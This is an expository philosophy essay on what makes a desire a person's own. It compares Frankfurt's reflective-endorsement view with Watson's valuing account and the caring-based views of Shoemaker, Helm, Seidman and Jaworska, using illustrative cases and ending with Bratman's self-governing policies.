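# Caring as a basis of identification without reflective endorsement

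## What does it mean to identify with a desire?

In the philosophy of action, a person identifies with a desire or other attitude when it is truly her own and part of her standpoint, rather than something that merely occurs in her mind. Philosophers call this feature of an attitude internality. A passing urge to throw her phone off a bridge may lack it, while her wish that her daughter recover from an illness normally has it. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. On one long-standing view, a desire becomes a person's own through reflective endorsement, meaning that she reflects on one of her motives and approves of it or of acting on it. A rival view holds that caring is enough, where caring is a lasting pattern of emotions and desires that respond to how well or badly its object is doing.

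Much of the modern debate goes back to an imaginary narcotics addict, whom the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). The addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to get free of it, but each time the craving comes he fights it and loses. If the strength of a desire is its power to produce action, the craving is his strongest desire. He also wants to stay off the drug. Both desires are literally his, since nobody else has them and nobody is forcing the drug on him. Yet it seems right for him to say that the force driving him is not his own, and that he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt wanted to know how that could be true.

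Frankfurt later compared the problem to one about bodies. A person who raises her arm to give a signal does something, but if her arm goes up in a spasm, something happens to her, even though the arm is hers. Frankfurt's *Identification and Externality* (1988), first published in 1977, starts from this contrast between activity and passivity. In a passage that Scanlon (2002) quotes in *Reasons and Passions*, Frankfurt applies the contrast to the mind. He says that some events in a person's mental history have their source outside him, and that calling them "his" is literally true but hides the interesting distinction. The comparison shows that there is a question about the mind too, but it doesn't answer it, because a spasm bypasses the mind altogether and a craving doesn't.

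### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt's 1971 answer starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. Someone can have such a desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while also wanting the opposite. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. If an addict's desire for a drug moves him to take it, that desire is his will, even if he loathes the desire.

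People can also have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. One of Frankfurt's cases is a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may even arrange things so that he can't. Wanting to have a desire is therefore not enough to identify with it.

Frankfurt thinks siding with a desire requires something more specific, which he calls a second-order volition. To have one is to want a certain desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one all the way to action. Suppose a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him to act. He must already want to concentrate, or there would be no such desire for him to favour. He has the will he wants if that desire does move him to act, but not if another desire does so instead, even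 though he still wants to concentrate.

The addict has two conflicting first-order desires and a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should win. By forming that volition, Frankfurt says, he makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the other. This is what identification is in the 1971 account. The addict's will is unfree because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by.

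Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict with a second addict who has the same physiology and, perhaps, the same conflict between craving and aversion. Frankfurt calls this second addict a wanton because he has no second-order volitions. A wanton can reason, and may be ingenious about getting the drug, but he has no view about which of his desires should move him, so he neither wins nor loses when one of them does. Frankfurt also classes all non-human animals and all very young children as wantons, though defenders of the caring view dispute this about the children.

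On Frankfurt's account, a person need not constantly examine her motives. Her second-order volitions need not be moral judgments, and she can form them capriciously. He also allows that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. Even the word "endorsement" may be too strong for his considered position. In *Identification*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, Holton interprets identification in Frankfurt's later writing as a matter of acceptance, so that a person can identify with a desire she doesn't approve of or thinks trivial.

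### Watson's alternative: valuing and wanting

The American philosopher Gary Watson agreed with Frankfurt that some desires are more a person's own than others, but thought Frankfurt was wrong about what makes them so. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) bases the difference on the distinction between wanting something and valuing it, which means judging it good or worth pursuing.

Watson's examples are cases where someone desires a thing without valuing it at all. A squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson thinks a lasting desire can be like this too. He contrasts a celibate, who sees some good in sex but more in abstaining, with a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. Unlike the celibate, this man doesn't think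 he would give up anything good by abstaining.

More often, a person values what she wants but wants it more strongly than she values it. In either case, whether a desire reflects her values depends on where it comes from and can't be determined from its object alone. A person can want to eat because she is hungry or because she judges that she needs the nourishment, and only the second desire comes from a judgment about what is good.

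Watson describes this with two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yields judgments of the form "the thing for me to do here, all things considered, is *a*". Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. The two overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly involves wanting it, but they can differ, which makes unfree action possible. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates more or less independently of what she judges worth doing. On this view, her standpoint consists of her values and does not include the desire to steal.

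Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of events backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to be effective. Once they have an answer, they want the corresponding desire to move them, so second-order volitions are by-products of deliberation. This seems a fair description of most deliberation. For example, someone choosing between two jobs thinks about the jobs rather than about which desire to act on.

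### The regress

Watson's best-known objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is itself just another desire. The volition is supposed to give one first-order desire a special standing, but we then need to explain what makes the volition the person's own. If the explanation is a third-order desire in its favour, the same question arises about that desire, and so on. A volition of any order can make the desire below it the person's own only if the volition is already her own. Otherwise, as Watson puts the point, it merely adds another contender to the conflict. A person might be a wanton with regard to her second-order volitions, having them but not minding which prevails.

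Frankfurt anticipated this objection in his 1971 essay and replied that a person can end the series of higher-order desires without ending it arbitrarily. When she commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. If she wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work, for example, asking whether she wants to want this has no point for her, though she is not indifferent about it.

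Watson objected that if a "decisive" commitment only means that the person declines to consider higher-order desires, the stopping place is arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment makes the desire hers, and the hierarchy plays no part in the explanation. Frankfurt does seem right that not asking a further question is different from being indifferent. But this supports Watson more than Frankfurt, because the difference lies in something about the person's attitude that the number of orders of desire doesn't capture.

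Frankfurt says that the essential mark of a wanton is that he does not *care* about his will. Watson asks why a person must care about her higher-order volitions, and in his introduction to the 1982 volume he says that higher-order motivation rules out wantonness only if one also cares about that motivation. Both use "care" as an ordinary word for whatever is still missing, and neither explains it in these passages.

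Watson's own account does better at stopping the regress. A person who sincerely disclaims a principle no longer holds it, though she may still have a craving she rejects. She can reject one of her values only on the basis of her other values, so if she set them all aside at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge them. This is why she can't ask of all her values together whether they are really hers. The account is less helpful in deciding whether a single judgment expresses a value. Watson mentions a person brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it and might still call it wicked, though she sees no justification for staying married. He classes her aversion with the appetites, as something she wants but does not value. He distinguishes the two by what she would articulate in a cool moment free of self-deception. But one already needs some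 idea of what she really values to know that she isn't deceiving herself.

A further difficulty is where the attitudes come from. In his 1982 introduction, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He adds in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own theory.

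Frankfurt kept revising his account and came to analyse identification as a kind of satisfaction with one's desires. Taylor rejects this analysis in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* because it still rests on the attitudes a person takes towards her desires. By the time of *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt thought the notion of wanting was overburdened and had supplemented it with the notions of caring and love.

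### Devotion without reflection

Another objection to both accounts is that they ask people to think too much. Frankfurt requires a person to be able to become critically aware of her own will, and Watson requires her to rank alternatives by their worth and have principles she is willing to defend. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good or coherent plans of life.

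Imagine that Rosa has shared a house with her older brother for thirty years. On icy nights she can't settle until she hears his car. When his doctor changed his diet, she learned to cook without salt, and when a scan of his came back clear, she was cheerful for a week. She has never asked herself whether she wants to be the kind of person who is moved by his welfare, or whether looking after him is a worthwhile way to spend a life. Yet her concern for him is about as much her own as anything could be, and nobody who knew her would say that it merely occurs in her, like a craving.

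A defender of Frankfurt or Watson can reasonably reply that Rosa *would* endorse her concern if someone asked her, and that perhaps both theories need only a standing readiness to endorse. Frankfurt's remarks about spontaneous kindness suggest this view. But the reply may get the explanation backwards. If Rosa said "of course I want to look after him", she would most naturally be reporting where she already stood. It would be odd to think that her answer, or the fact that she would have given it, made the concern hers during all the years when nobody asked.

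That argument about explanation isn't decisive, because concern and hypothetical endorsement occur together in Rosa's case. In harder cases, concern occurs without endorsement. On one reading of the novel, Huckleberry Finn protects his friend Jim while judging that he ought to turn him in. Young children and some people with dementia seem to be devoted to others without being able to examine their motives.

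Scanlon reaches a related conclusion using the example of a marriage. He imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans, so he has to remind himself to go back and consider them. His wife might appreciate the effort but still wish it weren't necessary. Since love and friendship depend so heavily on immediate feeling, Scanlon finds it odd to deny that such reactions fully belong to the person who has them. He still connects these reactions to reason, since he thinks of them as attitudes that, in a fully rational person, would respond to that person's judgment.

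In *Caring and Internality*, Agnieszka Jaworska (2007) argues that neither caring nor internality needs to depend on reflectiveness or evaluation, which rules out both Frankfurt's account and Watson's. She notes that Frankfurt set out to avoid the traditional, overintellectualized emphasis on reasoning about action, but she thinks he kept too much of it by making the capacity to reflect on one's own motives central to his account.

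### Ownership, autonomy, responsibility and moral standing

This literature is hard to follow partly because "is the desire really his?" can stand for several questions. Ownership, or internality, concerns whether an attitude belongs to a person's own standpoint. Autonomy concerns whether he governs himself when he acts. Responsibility concerns whether he can properly receive credit or blame, and moral standing concerns what other people owe him. Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others.

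Ownership and autonomy are the easiest pair to confuse. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, states the usual link between them, which is that people act autonomously when they identify with the desires that move them. The 1971 essay describes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to revive the craving if it faded. By Frankfurt's test the desire is his own, but it would have driven him to the drug whether he liked it or not. Frankfurt concludes that the man takes the drug freely although his will is not free. One can accept Frankfurt's account of whose desire it is and still be unsure whether the man is governing himself.

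The willing addict also shows why responsibility needs separate treatment. Frankfurt holds that he may be morally responsible for taking the drug, because responsibility does not require a free will. Scanlon observes that the unwilling addict happens to lack both internal freedom and responsibility, whereas the willing addict shows that the two are separate questions. He adds cases where people are open to criticism without identifying with anything relevant. A negligent person may never have considered whether the situation called for care. Someone else may be full of envy, reject it, and behave impeccably by sheer effort, yet Scanlon thinks the envy still bears on a moral assessment of him. If that is right, an attitude can count against a person who has disowned it. The reverse also seems possible, since a small child's attachment to her grandfather could be entirely her own without her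 being a fit target for blame when she acts on it.

The risk of confusing identification with moral standing comes mostly from vocabulary. Frankfurt uses "person" for creatures with second-order volitions, a usage he grants in a footnote is somewhat arbitrary. Wantons are not persons in this sense, but that doesn't imply that they matter less. Some writers connect the two topics. Packard, in *Marginal Agents*, draws out what Jaworska's conception of caring implies for the moral status of marginal agents, the literature's term for people such as young children or Alzheimer's patients whose autonomy is in doubt. The capacity to care may give a creature a special claim on others, but that would need a separate argument, and the capacity could at most be one source of moral standing among several. A dog with no second-order volitions can still be in pain, and its pain is a reason to stop hurting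 it whichever theory of identification is correct.

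## What is caring, if it is not a judgment?

Frankfurt's thinking about identification gradually moved from desires to caring. In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) describes someone who cares about a thing as invested in it, so that she stands to lose if it does badly and to gain if it does well. He also thinks we learn more about a person's will from what she cares about than from what she decides. In a passage that Szabat quotes in a Polish study of his work, Frankfurt explains that a decision may concern only what someone intends her will to be, which isn't necessarily what it is. For example, a woman can decide she is finished with an old friend and notice a month later that she is anxious about his operation.

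Imagine Joan, whose five-year-old son Sam is in hospital with pneumonia. Frankfurt's description of being invested fits her well, because when Sam has a bad night, she does too. Frankfurt based his account of caring on a special kind of wanting, although this description sounds like one of emotions and he could have based his account on those instead.

### Wanting to go on wanting

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. A man may be willing to be moved by that wish, but he would not mind if it disappeared. When someone cares about a thing, she wants to *go on* wanting it, at least until she gets it. She feels she has lapsed if she neglects the desire, and she is disposed to try to revive it if it starts to fade. Frankfurt calls this a commitment to the desire.

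The crumb example also shows that, for Frankfurt, a person can identify with a desire without caring about its object. The man accepts his wish without resistance, so the wish is his own, yet he doesn't care about the crumb. A person can fully accept a desire in a moment, but caring gives their desires some continuity over time.

A person can also care about something without ranking it first. Nimtz (2000), explaining Frankfurt's account in "On Caring" (1999), describes someone who wants to go to a concert but decides to help a friend instead. If he cares about the concert, he still wants to be there and wants that desire to last.

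For Frankfurt, caring about something doesn't require judging it good. In the lectures, he points out that people reasonably take no interest in many things they acknowledge to be valuable. He thinks love, which he treats as one mode of caring, doesn't require a judgment of value either. Children seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them. The love doesn't ordinarily come from noticing some exceptional merit in the child. To that extent Frankfurt has moved further from Watson, for whom a person's standpoint consists of her judgments about what is worth doing.

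But Frankfurt still requires reflection, because a desire to keep a desire is a higher-order desire. In *The Reasons of Love* he says that caring depends on the human capacity to have attitudes about one's own attitudes. In the lectures he still denies this capacity to small children and non-human animals. The reflection can be slight. A person may respond to her own desires in passing and without full awareness, so Joan need never have told herself that she wants to keep wanting Sam to get well. It might be enough that she would be appalled to find her concern fading.

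A desire could last for years through inertia, like a tune that stays in someone's head, without the person doing anything to sustain it. Frankfurt thinks that by caring, people take an active part in what they continue to want, and that someone who cared about nothing would have no such part.

The philosopher Bennett Helm thinks this still gets caring wrong. In *Freedom of the Heart*, he objects to an earlier version of the account, which holds that caring is wholeheartedly endorsing a desire, but most of his objections also apply to the later version. One of his examples is a spurned parent who wishes he didn't care so much about his child. He doesn't want to go on wanting the child's good, but he still cares. Another is a 1950s housewife who has never considered whether she wants to spend her life running a home, but takes great pride in running it well.

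Frankfurt could answer the second example by saying that her commitment is tacit. The spurned parent is harder for him to explain. *The Reasons of Love* allows that a person can love something while not wanting to love it, and describes such a person as divided against himself. That may be true of the parent. But if he does love the child, his love can't consist in wanting to keep the desire, unless part of him is still committed to it.

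Helm also argues that endorsement isn't sufficient for caring. Someone can wholeheartedly endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine without caring about them. Suppose she also wants the desire to last, and sets calendar reminders so that it won't fade. She now seems to meet Frankfurt's later test. But if she read that the relief convoy had never arrived and felt nothing, it would be strange to say that she cared about the people waiting for it, even though she is committed to her desire to help them.

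### What Joan can't bring herself to do

Frankfurt's other main idea about caring is volitional necessity, which applies when a person cannot help caring about something and therefore cannot bring herself to do certain things. Suppose Joan has a job interview in another city. Her sister offers to sit with Sam, the doctors say he is stable, and Joan agrees that it would be sensible to go. At the door of the ward she finds that she can't. Nothing is holding her there, and she has the strength to walk to the lift. Frankfurt says that in such cases a person may think an action appropriate, or even required, and still be unable to muster the will to do it.

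Frankfurt compares this limit with the limits of logic. Joan can conceive of abandoning Sam, which would be impossible if it involved a contradiction, but doing it is what Frankfurt calls "unthinkable" for her. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but he thinks something would be wrong with anyone who had to weigh up the choice, even if they decided to spare the world, because destroying it should never have been an option for them.

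Love involves two of these necessities. The lover can't help loving, and therefore can't help treating the good of what he loves as a powerful reason to act. Caring in general needn't be like this. For example, Joan cares about her garden but could probably give it up.

An addict can't help himself either, so Frankfurt needs to distinguish Joan's inability from a compulsion. In *The Reasons of Love*, he says that the lover is constrained by his own will and not by an alien force. In the 1982 essay, he explains that the person gives in to the constraint because she is unwilling to oppose it, and is also unwilling to change that unwillingness. So to explain what makes the necessity Joan's own, Frankfurt again relies on an attitude she takes towards her own will.

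Frankfurt also thinks people need such limits. Without some things she cannot help caring about, he argues, a person's will would be too empty for her to be autonomous, and her decisions would be arbitrary. John Davenport rejects this argument in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*. He holds that people can form autonomous cares while alternatives remain open. If he is right, a care can be fully a person's own even if she could have failed to have it.

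Volitional necessity, though, seems to count against Frankfurt's view of the role of reflection. He holds that love isn't under the direct control of the will, isn't a conclusion from reasons, and can be caused by almost anything. A toddler's love for her grandfather fits this description, and it is hard to see why she would also need desires about her desires to love him.

### Shoemaker on emotions and identification

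In his paper of 2003, David Shoemaker keeps Frankfurt's thought that people are invested in what they care about, and explains the investment by way of the emotions. Shoemaker (2003), in *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, holds that a theory of free agency has to account for both alternative possibilities and self-determination. His subject is self-determination, and in particular how compatibilists treat it. (Compatibilists are philosophers who think people could be free even if earlier causes determined everything they did.)

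On Shoemaker's account, to care about something is to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. Joan is frightened when Sam's temperature climbs and relieved when it comes down. She is angry if a nurse forgets his medicine, and she will grieve if he dies. Her caring could not exist without these emotions, so they are more than evidence of it. Someone who would be unmoved by both Sam's death and his recovery would not count as caring about him.

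Joan's emotions follow how Sam is doing, which may differ from how he feels. Quigley (2015), in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*, defines emotional caring roughly as having emotions that fit another person's well-being, for that person's sake, and empathy as feeling what you think the other person is feeling. If Sam is feverish and giggling at the ceiling, an empathetic visitor might be amused, but Joan is terrified because the giggling is a bad sign.

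Cares also give rise to desires. When Sam's breathing quickens, Joan wants to find a nurse. When he falls asleep, she wants the people in the corridor to be quiet. If a doctor told her that visitors were spreading infection on the ward, she would want to leave, although a minute earlier she had wanted to stay. These desires have different objects, and two of them conflict, but they make sense together because each comes from her caring about Sam, given what she believes about his situation.

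This gives Shoemaker an account of identification, on which Joan identifies with the desire that moves her when it depends on something she cares about. She wants to stay by the bed because she cares about Sam, so she identifies with that desire. Suppose she also smokes and hates it, and a craving sends her down to the car park just as the consultant is due. She would have had the craving whether Sam was better or worse, and suppose nothing else she cares about explains it. Then she doesn't identify with it. The account doesn't require her to examine her desires or decide which of them to endorse.

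So for Shoemaker, identification is not something a person does. Joan may discover what she identifies with by noticing what frightens her. Placencia (2010), in *Am I Who I Say I Am?*, defends a similar view of social roles such as being a parent. He argues that people identify with a role when they care about it, and that this caring is an emotional attunement that sometimes operates below self-reflective awareness.

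The account doesn't by itself settle what to say when cares conflict. If Joan cares about her work and a client rings while she is at the bedside, her desire to answer depends on a care, just as her desire to ignore the phone does. It seems right that both desires are hers, because her standpoint includes both concerns. But if we want to know which desire better represents her standpoint, we need some way to compare cares, perhaps by how much she would suffer if each thing she cares about went badly.

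### Does caring contain an evaluation?

Joan's fear for Sam seems to involve taking his illness to be bad. If it does, caring may contain a judgment, and a creature that can't make such judgments may be unable to care.

Helm thinks emotions evaluate things, but that the evaluation isn't a separate judgment. He later called emotions "felt evaluations". When Joan is afraid, she feels Sam's danger as bad, rather than first concluding that it's bad and then becoming upset. One reason to believe this is that emotions can be mistaken in a way that other unpleasant feelings can't. If Joan has misread the monitor, a nurse can tell her that her fear is unfounded, but it would make no sense to tell her that a headache is unfounded.

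For Helm, caring is a pattern of emotions and desires with a common focus, not any single emotion. The pattern includes responses the person would have if things went differently. It is rational in the sense that having some of these responses means one ought to have others. If Joan hopes that the antibiotics will work, she ought to be disappointed if they don't, and if his recovery is worth hoping for, it should also be worth some effort. If the pattern has too many gaps, it no longer makes sense to say that she cares. Caring is compatible with some ambivalence, so the spurned parent can still count as caring.

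This account is circular, because Joan's emotions respond to the importance Sam has for her, yet he has that importance because her emotions and desires form the pattern. Helm accepts the circularity and thinks it harmless, since whether one emotion is appropriate depends on how it fits with the rest. He answers the regress that troubled Frankfurt in the same way. Joan doesn't need a further attitude to endorse her fear, because fitting the pattern makes the fear part of her caring.

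Helm distinguishes caring from valuing. In his sense, a person values something when they are concerned with their own caring about it because of the kind of person they find worth being. His example is Martin, an executive devoted to his career, who sees "intellectually" that he and his children are missing something. Martin feels no great loss, but he wants to become a father who minds. If he succeeds, he will care about his daughter's football team and be disappointed when it loses. He will also value this caring, and so be ashamed if he catches himself thinking about the office during the match. On Helm's view, dogs and cats can care, but they can't be ashamed of what they care about. He calls them emotional wantons. So a being that can't form evaluative judgments can still care if its emotions and desires are connected in the right way.

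Jeffrey Seidman takes a more demanding view in *Valuing and Caring* (2009). He argues that valuing something, in roughly Watson's sense, just is caring about it. He thinks caring has a cognitive part as well as an emotional one, so this doesn't reduce valuing to feeling. Someone who cares about a thing is disposed to believe that it gives her reasons to act and to feel in certain ways. The disposition is defeasible, so something else may prevent the belief from forming.

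If Seidman is right, a being that can't have beliefs about reasons can't fully care, however devoted it seems. Which beings this excludes depends on how sophisticated the beliefs have to be. A four-year-old who says "we have to be quiet because Granny's poorly" is treating her grandmother's illness as a reason, even if she has no general idea of what a reason is. A dog that lies by its sick owner's bed is much less likely to be treating the illness as a reason.

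In *Five Theses About Caring*, Aaron Smuts also holds that to care is to value, but he thinks some animals can care, which implies that some animals value things. Seidman may accept the same equation and still disagree with him about whether a dog can care, so equating caring with valuing doesn't settle whether a being without evaluative judgments can care. That depends on how much thought valuing requires. Smuts thinks caring is probably a basic psychological state that can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion.

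Other philosophers, Jaworska among them, keep evaluation out of caring. Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, opposes the widespread view that emotions represent their objects and are fitting when they do so accurately. He thinks people express their cares and commitments through their emotions. On this view, Joan's fear is the form her caring takes when Sam is in danger. She doesn't learn from it that his illness is bad. Pål-Wallin still describes cares as part of a person's "evaluative orientation", but "evaluative" is a flexible term, and a being could presumably have such an orientation without ever judging anything to be good.

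Once the elastic word is set aside, much of the disagreement between Helm and these last writers concerns the nature of emotion, and both sides can agree that a creature without evaluative judgments may care. Seidman's view makes a larger difference, because it treats a belief about reasons as part of caring. Most adults who care do have such a belief, and even Frankfurt says that a lover takes the good of the beloved as a reason. But a man might be miserable for a weekend whenever his local football club loses, while sincerely thinking that this is ridiculous and that the result gives nobody any reason to be sad. Seidman can say that the man is disposed to believe otherwise and that his better judgment suppresses the belief. Perhaps so, but the main evidence for the suppressed belief is his misery, which his emotions already explain. It seems simpler to think that caring usually leads people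 to see reasons, if they can think about reasons at all, than that seeing reasons is part of caring.

### Calm carers and strong feelings

If caring consists largely of emotional dispositions, people who care without feeling much look like counterexamples. Joan feels nothing about Sam while she is asleep, and on a working day when he is well, she may not think of him for hours. In an emergency, she may be calmer than anyone else there. Frankfurt's account handles these cases easily, because in *The Reasons of Love* he treats love as less a matter of feeling than of how a person's will is configured.

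The usual reply is that a disposition can exist while nothing triggers it. This is why Helm includes what a person would feel in other circumstances. The calm mother in the emergency may also be more emotional than she looks. Quigley says that an emotional episode can include, besides conscious feeling, changes in the body, readiness to act, and a shift of attention. He leaves open which, if any, are essential. Joan may notice a change in Sam's breathing before the nurse does, and not feel frightened until she is driving home.

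This reply has to be restricted, because almost anyone would feel something about almost anything under some conditions. Joan would probably weep over the patient in the next bed if she got to know him, but that doesn't mean she cares about him now. Whether she does depends on what she would feel, as she is now, if she learned that things had gone well or badly for him.

Depression is a harder case. Suppose severe depression has flattened Joan's emotions, and for months she gets Sam to his appointments and gives him his medicine without feeling fear or relief. If her fear would return as soon as the depression lifted, we can say the illness is masking her care, much as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. But suppose her feelings are gone for good, and she keeps looking after Sam because she is determined to. Helm would have to say that she no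 longer cares about him, since he thinks it makes no sense to attribute caring to someone who wouldn't respond emotionally no matter what happened. Many people would find that harsh, and would say that she shows how much she cares every time she gets out of bed. Frankfurt's account fits their judgment better. A defender of the emotional account can reply that Joan still has a commitment, which may be admirable and her own, but that she has lost something she would be right to miss. That reply is reasonable, but it means the emotional account doesn't capture everything people call caring.

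Strong emotion without caring raises the opposite problem. A man sobs at the end of a film about a lost dog and forgets the dog within minutes. A driver is furious with a stranger who cuts in front of her. The man need not care about the dog, nor the driver about the stranger. Helm's requirement that emotions form a pattern deals with most such cases, since an isolated outburst isn't part of a wider set of hopes, fears and desires about the same thing. He distinguishes an emotion that fits no pattern from one that fits a pattern but is unwarranted. Joan's panic over the misread monitor was unwarranted, but it was a response to something she cares about.

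Someone can also have a pattern of strong emotions about another person without caring about him. An envious colleague may follow a rival's career for decades, unhappy at each promotion and delighted by each failure. By Quigley's definition, he doesn't care about the rival, because his emotions aren't congruent with the rival's well-being.

The definition also requires that the emotions be for the other person's sake, which matters when they do match how that person is doing. A father might be anxious before his son's exams and overjoyed by good results only because he dreads looking like a failure to his own brothers. What he cares about depends on whether he would still be upset if his son did badly and the brothers never heard about it. If he wouldn't, he cares about his reputation, and his son's results matter to him only as a means to it.

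## Why is a care one's own without being endorsed?

Jaworska thinks that anyone who cares about something already has an attitude that is their own, whether or not they endorse it. Someone could instead accept that caring is a pattern of emotions and desires but agree with Frankfurt that identification requires endorsement. On this mixed view, Rosa's concern for her brother exists without any reflection, but it becomes her own only once she endorses it. One reason to hold this view is that a person can have a regular pattern of responses that is no part of her standpoint, such as sneezing from hay fever whenever there is pollen.

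### An argument from people who don't reflect

Her argument starts with people who care about things but rarely or never reflect on their motives. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some young children and some people with Alzheimer's disease care about things.
2. These children and patients reflect on their own motives little or not at all.
3. So caring does not depend on reflection (from 1 and 2).
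4. Caring is always internal. If a person cares about something, her caring is part of her own standpoint.
5. So these children and patients have internal attitudes (from 1 and 4).
6. So internality does not depend on reflection either (from 2 and 5).

Someone who holds the mixed view can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4, so a great deal depends on whether caring is always internal. As Packard reports, Jaworska calls cares "invariably internal" and denies that anyone can be a "passive bystander" to her own caring. A person can be something like a bystander to a craving, waiting for it to pass. It is harder to imagine Rosa waiting for her concern for her brother to pass. She might notice with detachment that her heart races when he is late. But she is also listening for his car and wanting him home, so it seems wrong to say that she has not taken a side.

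Frankfurt can agree that cares are always a person's own, because he thinks they include a commitment to one's own desires. That commitment is reflective, so Jaworska needs another explanation of why cares are a person's own.

The argument also seems to hold if small children reflect a little, which step 2 allows by saying "little or not at all". A defender of Frankfurt might reply that a small child reflects just enough to care. But if reflection made caring possible, we would expect people who can barely reflect to be barely able to care. A three-year-old who can say nothing about her motives may be as devoted to her grandmother as her ten-year-old brother is. If so, her trace of reflection doesn't seem to explain her devotion.

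Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only the view that *every* internal attitude depends on reflection. Reflection may still be one way of making an attitude one's own. Suppose a man decides, after months of thought, to give a tenth of his income to a hospital he has never seen. His commitment might be his own before he has any feelings about the hospital. Jaworska also claims that caring is independent of evaluation, but to show this she would need to add that some of these children and patients care about things without judging them to be good.

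### Finding out what one cares about

Another of Jaworska's arguments against the need for reflection is that ordinary adults sometimes discover what they care about. Suppose Nadia has said for years that she can't wait to leave the fishing town where she grew up, and she moves to the capital. The next winter, a storm breaks the town's harbour wall. She can't concentrate at work, she rings her cousins twice a day, and she is furious with a minister who calls the town a lost cause. She tells a friend, "I suppose I care about the place."

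As Packard reconstructs the argument, if caring required reflection, Nadia would have had nothing to discover, because she would already have endorsed her concern for the town by the time she counted as caring about it. Since people do seem to make real discoveries of this kind, caring can exist before any endorsement. Packard adds that Jaworska doesn't deny that people can examine their cares, or that examining them often changes them. Nadia might think about the town for a month and decide to move back, or she might gradually stop caring about it.

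Frankfurt could reply that Nadia had endorsed her concern without noticing, and that she later discovered this endorsement. This is hard to rule out, but nothing in her behaviour suggests it, since for years she did what she could to leave the town behind. Some discoveries are also unwelcome. A man who has decided, with relief, that his marriage is over may be dismayed to find, when his wife falls ill, that he still loves her. It is strange to attribute an unnoticed endorsement to him when he is aware of wishing he felt otherwise.

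A more serious limitation is that people can discover cravings too. A smoker who thought he had lost interest in cigarettes may walk past a crowded pub and find that he badly wants one. So Nadia's discovery of her concern supports the claim that caring doesn't need endorsement, but it doesn't show that the concern was her own. She would probably say that she had cared about the town all along and had been wrong about herself, and this does suggest that the concern was her own. The smoker needn't think he was wrong about himself in this way, since he may only have been wrong about how long nicotine cravings last. But this is a difference in how the two would talk, and it needs an explanation.

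### How caring connects a person's psychology

On Jaworska's account, a care is one's own because of what it does in a person's mind. It joins emotions, dispositions to have further emotions, desires and plans that all concern one object. The person treats this object as important, and the rest of the pattern follows from that. In passages that Wonderly quotes from the 2007 article, Jaworska says that caring "imbues the object with importance" and that this importance can help "to weave the web of unified agency". A person can treat something as important without judging that it is. A two-year-old treats her blanket as important if she looks for it at bedtime, cries when it is in the wash and won't leave the house without it.

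Caring connects the parts of a person's mental life at a single time, which is what Jaworska means by psychological unity. On an icy night, Rosa's fear, her reluctance to go to bed and her decision to leave the porch light on all come from her concern for her brother.

Caring also connects different times in a person's life, which is what Jaworska means by continuity. It connects Rosa's fear before the scan with her relief after it. A doctor's warning from years ago explains why she doesn't salt the soup today, and her plan to drive her brother to the clinic in the spring will shape what she does then. *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* (Hirsch, 2023) quotes Jaworska's conclusion that cares are "more strongly our own" than other attitudes because they connect parts of our psychology and support its unity and continuity. The quotation appears to come from *Caring, minimal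 autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, a later chapter in which Jaworska considers patients who choose against their professed values.

### What Jaworska takes from Bratman

The link between continuity and ownership goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. He starts from a view of personal identity, inspired by John Locke, that someone remains the same person over time because of psychological connections between her earlier and later selves. For example, she remembers what she did last week, carries out intentions she formed last month, and keeps most of her beliefs and aims from one year to the next.

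Intentions and plans are especially good at creating these connections. If Ahmed decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday, his decision settles what he does on Friday and stops him from agreeing to be somewhere else. Bratman is particularly interested in what he calls self-governing policies, standing commitments about how much weight to give one's desires when deciding what to do. Suppose Ahmed's policy is to give no weight to his desire for revenge when he deals with colleagues. He still has the desire, sometimes vividly, but doesn't treat it as a reason for how he acts toward them.

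Bratman thinks the policy, and not the desire for revenge, speaks for Ahmed because of the policy's role in his life. It organizes his thinking and conduct over the years, and so helps constitute the continuity that makes him the same person throughout. Bratman doesn't appeal to a further policy in favour of this one, which would restart the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account. He does require that Ahmed have no other policy of this sort that conflicts with it. An attitude can therefore have authority because of its role in a person's life, whether or not the person has a further attitude in favour of it.

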